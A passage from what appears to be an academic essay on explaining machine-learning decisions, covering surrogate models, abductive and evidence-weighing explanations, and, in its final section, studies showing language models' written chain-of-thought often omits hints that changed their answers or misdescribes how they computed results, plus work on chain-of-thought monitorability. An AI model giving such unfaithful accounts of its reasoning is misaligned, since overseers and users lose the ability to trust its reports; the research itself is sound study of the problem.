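Someone like CK may care more about whether a model's decision was justified than about how the model works. Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people can often judge this from a brief explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli thinks this kind of description is worth using if it makes a system's behaviour easier to predict, but he doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs.

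People routinely accept explanations of this kind from each other. If a council bans tall buildings because it believes they would spoil nearby recreational areas, residents can argue about the decision without examining the councillors' brains. Since machines are taking over decisions that people used to make, Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more from machines than from people. He requires an explanation to be short enough to understand and to predict the system's behaviour, including on new inputs, at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs.

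Zerilli's best example is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the classifier relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photos had snow and the husky photos didn't. In Zerilli's terms, the classifier believed that snow indicated a wolf. Anyone who knows that snow isn't part of a wolf can reject the decision, and a full description of the network wouldn't strengthen the objection.

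The account is weaker when a surrogate cites race although the target model uses only age and criminal history. Zerilli agrees that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, but says it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reflect a real correlation. This overvalues prediction. A defendant who challenged the score as directly based on race would be told, truthfully, that the model doesn't use race. They might never learn that they should have challenged the use of their criminal history.

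Zerilli argues that accurate predictions help verify an explanation. But a rule based on race and a rule based on age and criminal history might predict the same scores for most real defendants, just as Hoffman's two formulas predicted the same ratings. To tell the rules apart, someone could change the race on a defendant's record and nothing else. Only the surrogate's score would change. Zerilli's requirement of accurate prediction would exclude the misleading explanation if it covered altered records like this one.

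He also says that the systems he has in mind are too simple to have hidden motives, so people can take their reasons at face value. Even if that is true of the target model, the person or company that provides the surrogate may have motives of their own. Lakkaraju and Bastani's result is relevant because a developer who wanted to protect an unfit model could choose the surrogate that made it look best.

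### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

Zerilli accepts that brief reasons are sometimes not enough. In one of his examples, data on pneumonia patients showed that those with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a model learned this pattern, a surrogate could express it in one short rule with perfect fidelity to the model. But a hospital that took the rule to mean that asthma patients needed less care could endanger them. Staff would need to know how hospitals had treated the patients in the data to recognize the danger, and neither the surrogate nor the target model contains that information.

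In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two complaints about models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. Making a model linear, monotonic or continuous, or giving it fewer inputs, helps with inscrutability but may not make the model any more intuitive.

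The legal scholar Paul Ohm imagined advertisers choosing which shoes to show people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Suppose the rule is to show sandals to anyone who eats melon. The model is simulatable because anyone could apply the rule to a customer and get the model's output. But they still wouldn't know why the rule works, or whether it would be fair to use the same rule for loans.

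According to Selbst and Barocas, most laws and technical methods deal only with inscrutability. They describe a model's rules to people, who then use intuition to decide whether the rules are acceptable. Intuition is good at catching obvious mistakes, such as the classifier that relied on snow. But machine learning is appealing partly because it finds real patterns that nobody would have thought of, and intuition is a poor guide to those because some will look wrong only because they are unfamiliar. Requiring models to use causes instead of correlations wouldn't solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising.

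A surrogate chosen for its familiarity can make intuition even less useful. If a credit model penalised CK for something as odd as her choice of fruit, she would want to know, and the oddness would be her best reason to ask questions. Equal weighting would have hidden the penalty behind a rule that sounds sensible, and she would be using her intuition to judge a rule that nobody had used to assess her.

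Selbst and Barocas propose that developers also document how they built a model, including the alternatives they considered and the constraints they worked under. In CK's case, the developers might record why they thought her socio-demographic data were relevant to whether she would pay a phone bill. She could not learn this from a surrogate, however closely it matched the model's outputs.

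## Whether basic inference steps could replace the surrogate model

A surrogate copies the target model's outputs and presents them in a form people already know, but it might be possible to give explanations in that form without a surrogate. For example, CK could be told that two facts in her file were enough to get her refused. This explanation applies a rule, which is one of the basic inference mechanisms behind the argument for familiar stand-ins. If a builder can get the explanation by querying the credit model directly, there is no need to fit a regression or a tree.

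An inference step could do a surrogate's job if it passed three tests.

1. Familiarity: people already use the step when they judge cases.
2. Definiteness: the step leads to a particular output, which someone can compare with the target model's.
3. Faithfulness: whatever the step implies about the target model is true.

Surrogate models are also made of basic inference steps. A path through a decision tree applies a chain of rules, and a linear model weighs factors. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) sort interpretable models by the reasoning they use. Linear models and GAMs are additive, rules and trees are logical, and models that look up past cases work by similarity. They say all three types align with human reasoning, but they did not test this on people.

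### Applying a rule

An abductive explanation, the formal alternative to surrogates mentioned earlier, is a set of facts that guarantees the model's output and contains no unnecessary ones. A simple procedure can find one.

1. Start with every fact about the case.
2. Remove one fact, and check whether any combination of values for the removed facts would change the output.
3. If it would, put the fact back. If not, leave it out.
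4. Do the same for each remaining fact.

The bail tree from earlier shows how an abductive explanation differs from a path. Suppose the prosecution didn't oppose bail, but the previous bench refused it, and the court makes a punitive decision. The path lists both facts as reasons for the decision, even though the first is in the defendant's favour. The abductive explanation includes only the bench's refusal, because the decision would also have been punitive if the prosecution had opposed bail.

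Abductive explanations can also handle interactions. When both switches in the exclusive-or model are on, the explanation has to include both, because changing either one would change the output. A linear fit, by contrast, gave both switches a weight of zero.

Abductive explanations take a familiar form, since people often state rules. They are also definite, because each makes a guarantee that one counterexample would disprove. A correct abductive explanation is always true of the model's outputs, though it may not show how the model reached them.

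A guarantee can be hard to prove. If 30 other yes-or-no facts could vary, there are over a billion combinations to check. Researchers can avoid checking each one by reasoning about the model's internal structure, but this requires access to that structure and a method designed for that type of model. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs can disprove a guarantee by finding a counterexample, but usually can't prove one.

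An abductive explanation can also be too narrow to be useful. The temperature model has only one input, so the explanation of the score for a patient two degrees below normal is that the patient is two degrees below normal. This is true but gives no information about any other patient.

*ReasonX* deals with this by letting people ask about ranges. Its introductory example is a decision tree that predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature and the number of degrees a heater adds. The water is liquid if the sum of the two is between 0 and 100. A user can enter only a room temperature of −10 and learn that the water will be liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

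To answer such a query, the program turns each path into a set of inequalities and joins the paths with "or". It then adds any facts the user supplies and works out what remains possible. If the user says that the heater can add at most 50 degrees, the range becomes 10 to 50. Each answer is another set of inequalities, so the user can query it further.

This would help with the three-leaf temperature tree. Someone who followed one patient's path would learn about either cold or fever, but if they asked which temperatures lead to a high score, they would learn that any temperature more than 1.5 degrees above or below normal does.

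But the program draws its conclusions from a decision tree. Its answers are faithful if the tree itself makes the decisions, but if the tree is a surrogate, conclusions that follow validly from it can be false of the target model. The program gives people a better way to query a surrogate but doesn't remove the need for one.

### Comparing with a similar case

The simplest model that compares cases is k-nearest neighbours. It stores past cases, finds the k most similar to a new one, and predicts the most common outcome among them. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate it with invented patients, described by their lung capacity and the carbon monoxide in their breath. Four of the five patients most similar to the new one didn't have Covid, so the model predicts that the new patient doesn't either, and the explanation is a list of those five patients.

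Comparing cases seems familiar. In the model DeLosh and colleagues proposed, people learning a relationship recall the nearest examples they know. But an explanation that compares cases depends on what counts as similar, and the list of patients doesn't show how the builder decided that.

Suppose a hospital wants to explain the score of the patient in the temperature model who is two degrees below normal by pointing to the most similar of the other four patients. If similarity means having a close temperature, the most similar patient is one degree below normal and has a score of 1. If it means being equally far from normal, the most similar patient is two degrees above and has a score of 4. The target model gives the patient being explained a score of 4, so only the comparison by distance from normal gives the right answer. Someone who knew to use that measure would already know most of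 how the model works.

The best measure for predicting a score can be a bad one for giving advice. A contrastive explanation points to a similar case with a different outcome. *ReasonX* gives the usual formula for finding one, from a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues. It looks for the case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's own case, f is the target model, y′ is the output they want, and d measures how different the two cases are. The method raises λ to force the new case's output towards y′.

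Suppose the cold patient wants a score of 1. If d is the difference in temperature, the nearest case is one degree below normal, so the advice is to warm up by one degree. If d compares distances from normal, one degree below and one degree above are equally near, so the method could advise the patient to warm up by three degrees. The hospital therefore needs one measure of similarity to predict the score and another to advise the patient.

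The choice of units also affects who counts as "similar". If the builder of the Covid model recorded lung capacity in millilitres instead of litres and didn't rescale it, differences in lung capacity would count a thousand times as much, and carbon monoxide would hardly matter. Guidotti and colleagues warn that the distance measure becomes hard for people to interpret when there are many features.

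A comparison between two cases is well defined once someone has chosen a measure of similarity, and anyone can check whether the target model gives both cases the same output. The comparison is a faithful explanation only if the target model works by retrieving cases. For any other model, a similar case is an example of the model's behavior, and the model may have produced its output without comparing the two.

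### Weighing evidence

A linear model weighs factors, but its weights are just numbers that make the fit as close as possible. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use a measure with a meaning of its own. The weight of evidence that a fact e gives to a hypothesis h is

woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the fact is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. By Bayes' rule,

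log odds after the evidence = log odds before + weight of evidence

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and a fever is four times as common among patients with flu as among the rest. The odds of flu before considering the fever are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. With natural logarithms of the odds, the multiplication becomes addition: −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81. If half the clinic's patients had flu, a fever would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8.

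The weight of the evidence is 1.39 in both clinics, and only the starting point differs. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues consider this separation an advantage because people, including experts, often neglect how common something was to begin with. Most explanation methods either don't show that starting point or mix it in with everything else.

They also break a complicated diagnosis into stages. The explanation might first weigh the evidence for a viral disease against a bacterial one, then the evidence for flu against other viral diseases. This is closer to how a doctor would explain a diagnosis than a single list comparing flu with everything else is.

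The weights of several facts add up, but each weight has to take account of the facts already counted. In the exclusive-or model, learning that the first switch is on gives no evidence about the output. Learning that the second is also on then makes the output certain. If the switches are counted in the opposite order, the first switch gets all the weight. The total is right in either order, unlike the total from a linear fit, but a reader who sees only the separate weights could easily conclude that one switch doesn't matter.

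People are used to weighing evidence, but the calculation may be unfamiliar. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's confidence is proportional to log odds. But when they interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who used their tool, some struggled with the idea of a prior probability, though most could still use the tool to answer questions. If some practitioners find prior probabilities difficult, people in CK's position probably will too.

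The log odds convert into a definite probability that someone can compare with the target model's. It is less certain that the explanation is faithful to the model. To explain a model's diagnosis, the probabilities must describe the patients the model labels as having flu, not the patients who really have it. Even then, they show only that fever is associated with that label, which the model may have assigned by following a list of rules.

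A Bayesian network is a set of linked probabilities that a computer can use to update several hypotheses at once. Experts may not explain these calculations the way a program would. In *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, Tesic and Hahn collected experts' explanations of a network's inferences, which revealed limitations in the algorithms that generate explanations automatically.

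### Reasons with a missing premise

People often give a reason without stating the rule that makes it a reason. Someone who suggests walking along Walnut Street because it's shorter doesn't add that shorter routes are better. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the stated reason (the street is shorter) the datum, and the general rule that connects it to the conclusion (shorter routes are better) the warrant.

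In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) studied how people use such arguments and then tried to generate them from statistical models. The study began with 12 excerpts from medical conversations in Norwegian hospital consultations, a Swedish textbook and discussions between American anaesthesiologists. Speakers consistently backed their judgments with either a fact about the patient or a general rule, but not both. One doctor wanted to X-ray a patient's lungs because her blood oxygen was "a bit lower than one would expect". The patient had to ask what the figure was (93%) and what a low figure might mean.

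Doctors gave colleagues exact numbers but tended to tell patients that their results were high, low or normal. Berman suggests that such words help the listener guess the unstated rule, since "lower than one would expect" implies that low oxygen is a bad sign. Nobody in the excerpts supported a judgment by citing a similar patient. This is slight evidence that comparing cases is less common in explanations than in thought, but there are only 12 excerpts, and Berman found the Norwegian ones by searching for the word "why".

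In the next study, 74 people rated ten pieces of music, and statistical models estimated their personalities from the ratings. Participants then chatted in pairs. One partner could see the other's results and how the models had produced them, while the other could only ask about them. Of the 35 chats, only nine dealt with what the estimates were based on.

One participant asked why they had scored low on openness, and their partner replied that it was because they didn't prefer "high-energy, loud music". The participant objected that none of the pieces had seemed loud or energetic, but then wrote "ok, I see". The partner never stated the general rule. In another chat, a participant said they liked death metal only slightly, and their partner said this explained their slightly low neuroticism score. The models had no information about death metal, so the partner had made up the explanation,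 although it looked the same as a real one.

Berman treats replies such as "this sounds about right" as signs that people understood, but notes that they may only have been confirming a fact about their own taste. In that case, they would have accepted the explanation without understanding the model.

### Generating reasons that don't mislead

An explanation with a missing premise can be true and still mislead. In one of Berman's examples, a bank adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income and grants the loan if the total is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets the loan because 3 + 1 = 4, and someone who earns €32,000 doesn't. The bank truthfully tells every applicant that it based its decision on their income. Rejected applicants will probably conclude that they earn too little.

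To avoid this, Berman generates explanations from generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. These models add up weighted inputs and then convert the total into a prediction with a function that never reverses direction. Berman compares each person with a reference case, usually an average patient. The contribution of input i is

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

where wᵢ is its weight, xᵢ is the person's value and rᵢ is the reference value.

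Suppose a model predicts whether back patients will be satisfied with surgery, and gives pain on a ten-point scale an invented weight of −0.2. If the average pain level is 6, pain contributes −0.2 × (4 − 6) = +0.4 for a patient at level 4. The datum is that the patient has relatively mild back pain. The warrant, which comes from the sign of the weight, is that the model associates milder pain with a higher chance of satisfaction.

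A patient who hears only the datum will probably guess the warrant, and Berman proves that the guess is right.

1. The explanation presents the pain level as a reason to expect satisfaction, so w(x − r) is positive.
2. It calls the pain mild, so x is less than r, and x − r is negative.
3. The weight w must therefore be negative.
4. Since the weight is the same for everyone, the model always predicts a better outcome for milder pain if nothing else changes.

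The proof also works in reverse, so a patient who hears only that milder pain improves the outlook can correctly conclude that their own pain is milder than average. Xuan and colleagues found that people often infer more than an explanation states. Berman's method allows such inferences and ensures that the most likely one is true.

Patients still need to know whom the model is comparing them with. Compared with an ideal surgery candidate whose pain level is 1, the same patient has relatively severe pain, which counts against them. Berman also prefers to say that "the model associates" mild pain with satisfaction, rather than that patients with mild pain are more satisfied. When inputs are correlated, a weight can have the opposite sign from the real relationship, as with the negative weight for rooms in the apartment model.

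Berman built a prototype for Swedish spine clinics, with 12 models covering three outcomes of surgery for each of four diagnoses. Four orthopaedic surgeons tried it, three at a workshop and one alone. The three at the workshop wrote down how they would explain a prediction to a patient, and one of them shared his answer. He mentioned long-lasting back pain, other diseases and the patient's age, all in ways that were consistent with the model. His answer shows that a surgeon can use the explanations correctly, but one answer can't show how often surgeons would, and no patients took part.

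Two of the surgeons weren't sure how to tell a patient that the predictions came from historical data. One asked if he could say that the predictions were based on patients who had given similar answers to the questionnaire. Patients would have found this easy to accept, but it was wrong, because the model used a single set of weights fitted to everyone with the diagnosis. Berman added a note to the tool explaining this.

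Reasons such as "relatively mild back pain" are familiar but only partly definite, because they give the direction of an effect without its size. Someone could check the direction by changing the pain level and running the model again. These reasons are faithful when a generalised linear model makes the predictions. If a hospital used a neural network and fitted a generalised linear model to it, Berman's proof would apply only to the surrogate.

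### When the missing rule is wrong

Berman's proof also assumes that each input always pushes the prediction in the same direction. One of the surgeons questioned this when he asked whether the effect of age on satisfaction was a curve. Berman found a slight curve that peaked at about age 35, but satisfaction was only a little lower among younger patients, so assuming a steady trend did little harm in that case.

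It does much more harm in the temperature model. Suppose a hospital tells a patient whose temperature is two degrees above normal, "Your risk is high because your temperature is high." Both halves are true, since the patient's risk score is 4 and the average is 2. But someone who hears this will probably infer that risk rises with temperature. The patient two degrees below normal also has a score of 4, though that rule would give them the lowest risk of the five.

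The proof fails at the third step because the model has no single weight for temperature. A nurse would know that the conclusion is false, but a patient's relative might believe it and stop worrying as the patient got colder.

The hospital could instead say, "Your risk is high because your temperature is far from normal." This suggests a rule that holds for all five patients, but someone first has to choose the right quantity, as with the straight line.

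Another option is to state the rule in both directions, such as "risk rises when a temperature is too high or too low." Berman points out that people can already use a rule together with its opposite. For example, someone who usually prefers short walks may reject a path as too short when they want exercise. Berman suggests extending the method to GAMs, whose curves can change direction. The program would then have to show people where the curve changes direction, or they would still assume a steady trend.

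### Two meanings of "monotonic"

Logicians also use the word "monotonic", but they apply it to reasoning instead of functions. A logic is monotonic if adding premises never cancels a conclusion. If C follows from A and B, then C also follows from A, B and D, whatever D is.

A deductive conclusion still holds when more facts are added. If every patient with a fever gets a blood test, and Anna is a patient with a fever, then she gets one. Learning that she is 40 or that she has a cough doesn't change the conclusion.

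Everyday reasoning often lacks this property, because people draw conclusions that hold unless something unusual is true, as they did in Byrne's experiment on lightning and forest fires. One of the doctors in Berman's excerpts suggested changing a patient's antidepressant because she had taken it for over two months, at an increased dose, without effect. If the patient then mentioned that she had felt much better since last week, the doctor would no longer have that reason to switch.

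A model can be a monotonic function even when reasoning about it is not monotonic, and vice versa. The temperature model is not a monotonic function, but anyone who knows the formula and the patient's temperature can deduce the score, and no further fact about the patient will change it. In Berman's models, milder pain always improves the predicted outcome, but someone might withdraw the conclusion "this patient will probably be satisfied, because her pain is mild" after learning that she is severely disabled.

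A surrogate that is monotonic in its inputs therefore matches people's expectation of steady trends, but not their habit of making exceptions when they reason.

Weighing evidence does allow for exceptions. In the clinic where half the patients have flu, a fever raises the probability to 80%, so a doctor might conclude that a patient has it. If the patient then has a negative test result that is eight times as likely without flu as with it, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 2, and the probability to 33%. (This assumes that having a fever doesn't affect how reliable the test is.)

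An abductive explanation has to include every fact needed to rule out exceptions. An abductive explanation of why the alcohol and sedative model gives someone a score of 5 must mention both drugs. A friend might say only that the person had been drinking, because everyone knew about the sedative.

A builder who wanted to give a short everyday reason could look for exceptions to it by testing the target model. The simplest method is to keep the stated reason fixed, change the other facts one at a time, and mention any change that alters the output. This method would work here because removing the sedative lowers the score from 5 to 1, so the explanation has to mention the sedative.

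Changing one fact at a time can also fail to show which facts mattered. Suppose the prosecution and the previous bench both opposed a defendant's bail, but the police did not. Removing either objection alone leaves the decision punitive, because the other is enough to make it so. A builder who stopped there would conclude that neither objection mattered, although the court would have granted unconditional bail if both had been absent.

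## Step-by-step explanations written by language models

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. When asked why it gave an answer, it can write an explanation that looks like everyday reasoning, such as applying a rule or weighing evidence, even if it reached the answer in some other way. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from a review whether a customer will buy a product. The review calls the product expensive, but of high quality and very useful. The model explains that the two positive points outweigh the negative one, so the customer will buy it. This resembles the explanation of why a logistic regression accepted a car, but nobody knows of any weights that the language model gave to these points.

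Step-by-step explanations written by language models are a strong test of the argument for familiar stand-ins, because they have the familiar form without a surrogate (a second model fitted to the first model's outputs). There is therefore no fidelity score to report. If a familiar form were enough to make an explanation good, these would be among the best available, and many researchers treat them that way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined recent papers that built chain-of-thought reasoning (steps that a model writes before its answer) into a model or dataset. It estimates that in 244 out of 1,000 papers, researchers also regarded the written steps as a way to make the model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, they did so in 16 out of 42.

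### Adding 36 and 59

At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method that schools teach, but the model's internals worked differently:

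1. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum and put it near 92.
2. Another part, running in parallel, worked out the last digit. The model had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two results. If the estimate had narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 would be the only candidate ending in 5.

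The explanation is right that the model dealt with the last digits separately, but wrong about carrying the 1 and adding the tens. No test of the model's sums could have revealed the error, because the school method gives the same result as any model that adds correctly. The method would therefore have perfect fidelity, as with the two programs that check whether a number is even.

To find out what the model did, Lindsey and colleagues had to examine its internal activity. A single unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes its activity hard to interpret, so they trained a "replacement model" to reproduce much of the original's internal activity using 30 million features. These are artificial units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. To learn what the addition features responded to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from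 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid of points.

They then traced which features contributed to which others as the model computed 95. They found the same features when the model was given only the sum and in the conversation where it explained itself.

The replacement model is itself a surrogate, although it copies internal activity as well as outputs. Lindsey and colleagues say that it captures the original model incompletely, that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. To test its explanations, they changed features in the original model and observed the effect on its output. The last-digit feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model predicted the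 year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, for which the right answer was 1995. When they replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is much better evidence than a close fit, because it tests the surrogate's explanation on the original model.

Other language models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating this helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

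Written explanations are sometimes right, though. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' tests, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active inside the model, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of a different disorder. The explanation had therefore named something that influenced the answer. A reader would probably find it about as convincing as the explanation of the sum, and couldn't tell from the text which one to believe.

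### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Claude wrote its account of the sum after answering. Steps written before an answer can influence it, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers can test whether those steps are complete by adding something to the question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether it appears in the steps.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models some prompts in which the right answers to the example questions followed a pattern, such as always being the first option. The patterns influenced the models' answers to new questions, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Agarwal and colleagues describe a model that had to decide whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence. When option B was "plausible", it chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When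 the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. Someone who knew little about football might accept either explanation if they saw only one.

More recent experiments use reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic study that added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it.

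Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and a similar set of hints:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Count the hint as influential if the answer changes to that option.
4. For those cases only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

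Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young judged these cases in two ways. The first used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Cases where it changed the answer | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
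|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
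| *All five* | *10,276* | *69.7%* | *82.6%* |

As judged by Sonnet, the models' rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained very little of the difference. The models were least likely to acknowledge the two hints that relied on social pressure: an expert's opinion and the model's own supposed earlier answer.

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. A phrase search counts "the professor believes the answer is C" as an acknowledgment even if the model then gives quite different reasons for choosing C. Sonnet judged whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion, which is closer to what someone receiving the explanation would want to know. The percentages depend so much on the method that they are hard to compare between studies. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests as possible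 reasons that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the model had changed.

Some of the answers may also have changed for other reasons. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the chosen wrong option to first place. Answers switched to that option in 186 of nearly 6,000 runs, or about 3%, compared with about 11% for the hint about an earlier conversation. If a few percent of answers would have switched anyway, some of the 650 cases in the table's first row involved no influence to acknowledge.

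What people learn also depends on whether they see a model's reasoning or only its final answer. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

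*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, and that equating the two assumes a model's computation can be written out as a series of steps. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false explanation. People leave things out too, and the readers of the heatwave explanation were glad not to be told that 35 is greater than 25, a step they could supply themselves. But if a model refused CK credit because of a note in her file and its explanation didn't mention the note, she could not have guessed the reason and would not know to contest it.

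### Tasks that are too hard without written steps

A model can copy an answer from a professor without mentioning it, but on a problem with many steps, it may have to write down intermediate results to reach the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper from Google, starts from this idea. If a model solves a difficult task, the necessary reasoning must have happened somewhere, so it makes sense to check whether the written steps contain that reasoning and whether a human user can follow them.

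In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took mathematics questions that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which are harder to guess than the multiple-choice answers used in earlier experiments at Anthropic, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue.

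Some of the clues took work to decipher. One was an email exchange about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. According to a second email, adding 4 to the solution would give the answer to the question. The model had to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and add 4 to get 15. To identify the clues that needed written steps, METR asked each model to solve the clues alone without writing any reasoning, and picked those where the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less.

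METR examined 21,272 runs with such clues. There were only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been labelling errors.

The result depends on METR's standard, which counts reasoning as faithful if it either shows every major step or acknowledges the clue. METR illustrates this with an invented chain of thought for the clue "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. This counts as faithful because it shows the whole calculation, even though the dream is made up. Under a stricter standard that required the model to mention the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even when the clues were hard. The looser standard might satisfy someone checking for a particular kind of reasoning, but not someone who wanted to know where the answer came from.

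METR also gave the written reasoning to another language model, OpenAI's o3, which had to decide whether the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Its flags would be less reliable if clue use were rare. If 100 out of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be right.

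There are two other reasons for caution. The first is that the models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt that made them rely on the clues more, and it acknowledges that this may also have made them mention the clues more often. The second is that models need written steps for fewer tasks as they improve. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out detailed intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that others are less able to detect what it is doing from its written reasoning.

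### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A language model can write an explanation for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one. In 2023, Si and colleagues found that language models helped people check whether claims were true, except when the models were convincingly wrong. Agarwal and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people may rely too much on written reasoning even when it is wrong.

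The saliency-map experiment suggests a reason. A strange map made people suspect that the classifier was wrong, but a language model usually supports a wrong answer with the kind of reasons a person would give, so readers may not notice anything strange.

Whether a careful reader can catch a mistake depends on where it is. Anyone who checks the steps will find an error such as 6 + 9 = 14, but checking may reveal nothing if every step looks reasonable and the answer actually came from a hint. In Young's experiment, the hints always pointed to wrong answers, so a model that followed a hint without acknowledging it had to support a wrong answer on other grounds. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people those grounds would have convinced.

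Another way to test an explanation is to see what people expect of the model after reading it. Chen and colleagues (2023), whose work Agarwal and colleagues also describe, measured what they called simulation precision:

precision = guesses that match the model's output / all guesses

A person reads the model's explanation of one answer and guesses what the model would output for other inputs. For instance, someone who had read the explanation of the product review would expect the model to predict a purchase if the product were cheap as well as useful. If the model predicted otherwise, the explanation would have misled them. Chen and colleagues found that precision, the share of guesses that match the model's outputs, was low, so the explanations gave people an inaccurate picture of how the models behaved.

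Precision is the closest thing to a fidelity score for written explanations, and like fidelity, it can be perfect even when the explanation is false. Someone who read Claude's false account of carrying the 1 could still correctly predict its answer to every sum it got right.

### How training can produce plausibility

Agarwal and colleagues argue that this gap is a likely result of how developers train language models.

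1. The models first learn from trillions of words of human writing. This rewards human-like text, so their explanations are plausible by default.
2. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's responses and the training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely.
3. The ratings reward explanations that seem coherent to the person reading them.
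4. The training therefore favours plausibility, and may do so at the expense of faithfulness.

A rater who saw two accounts of how Claude added 36 and 59 could not tell which was true, and would probably prefer the one that describes the method they learned at school. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a similar point about models that have not been specially trained to reason. The steps these models write out are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output.

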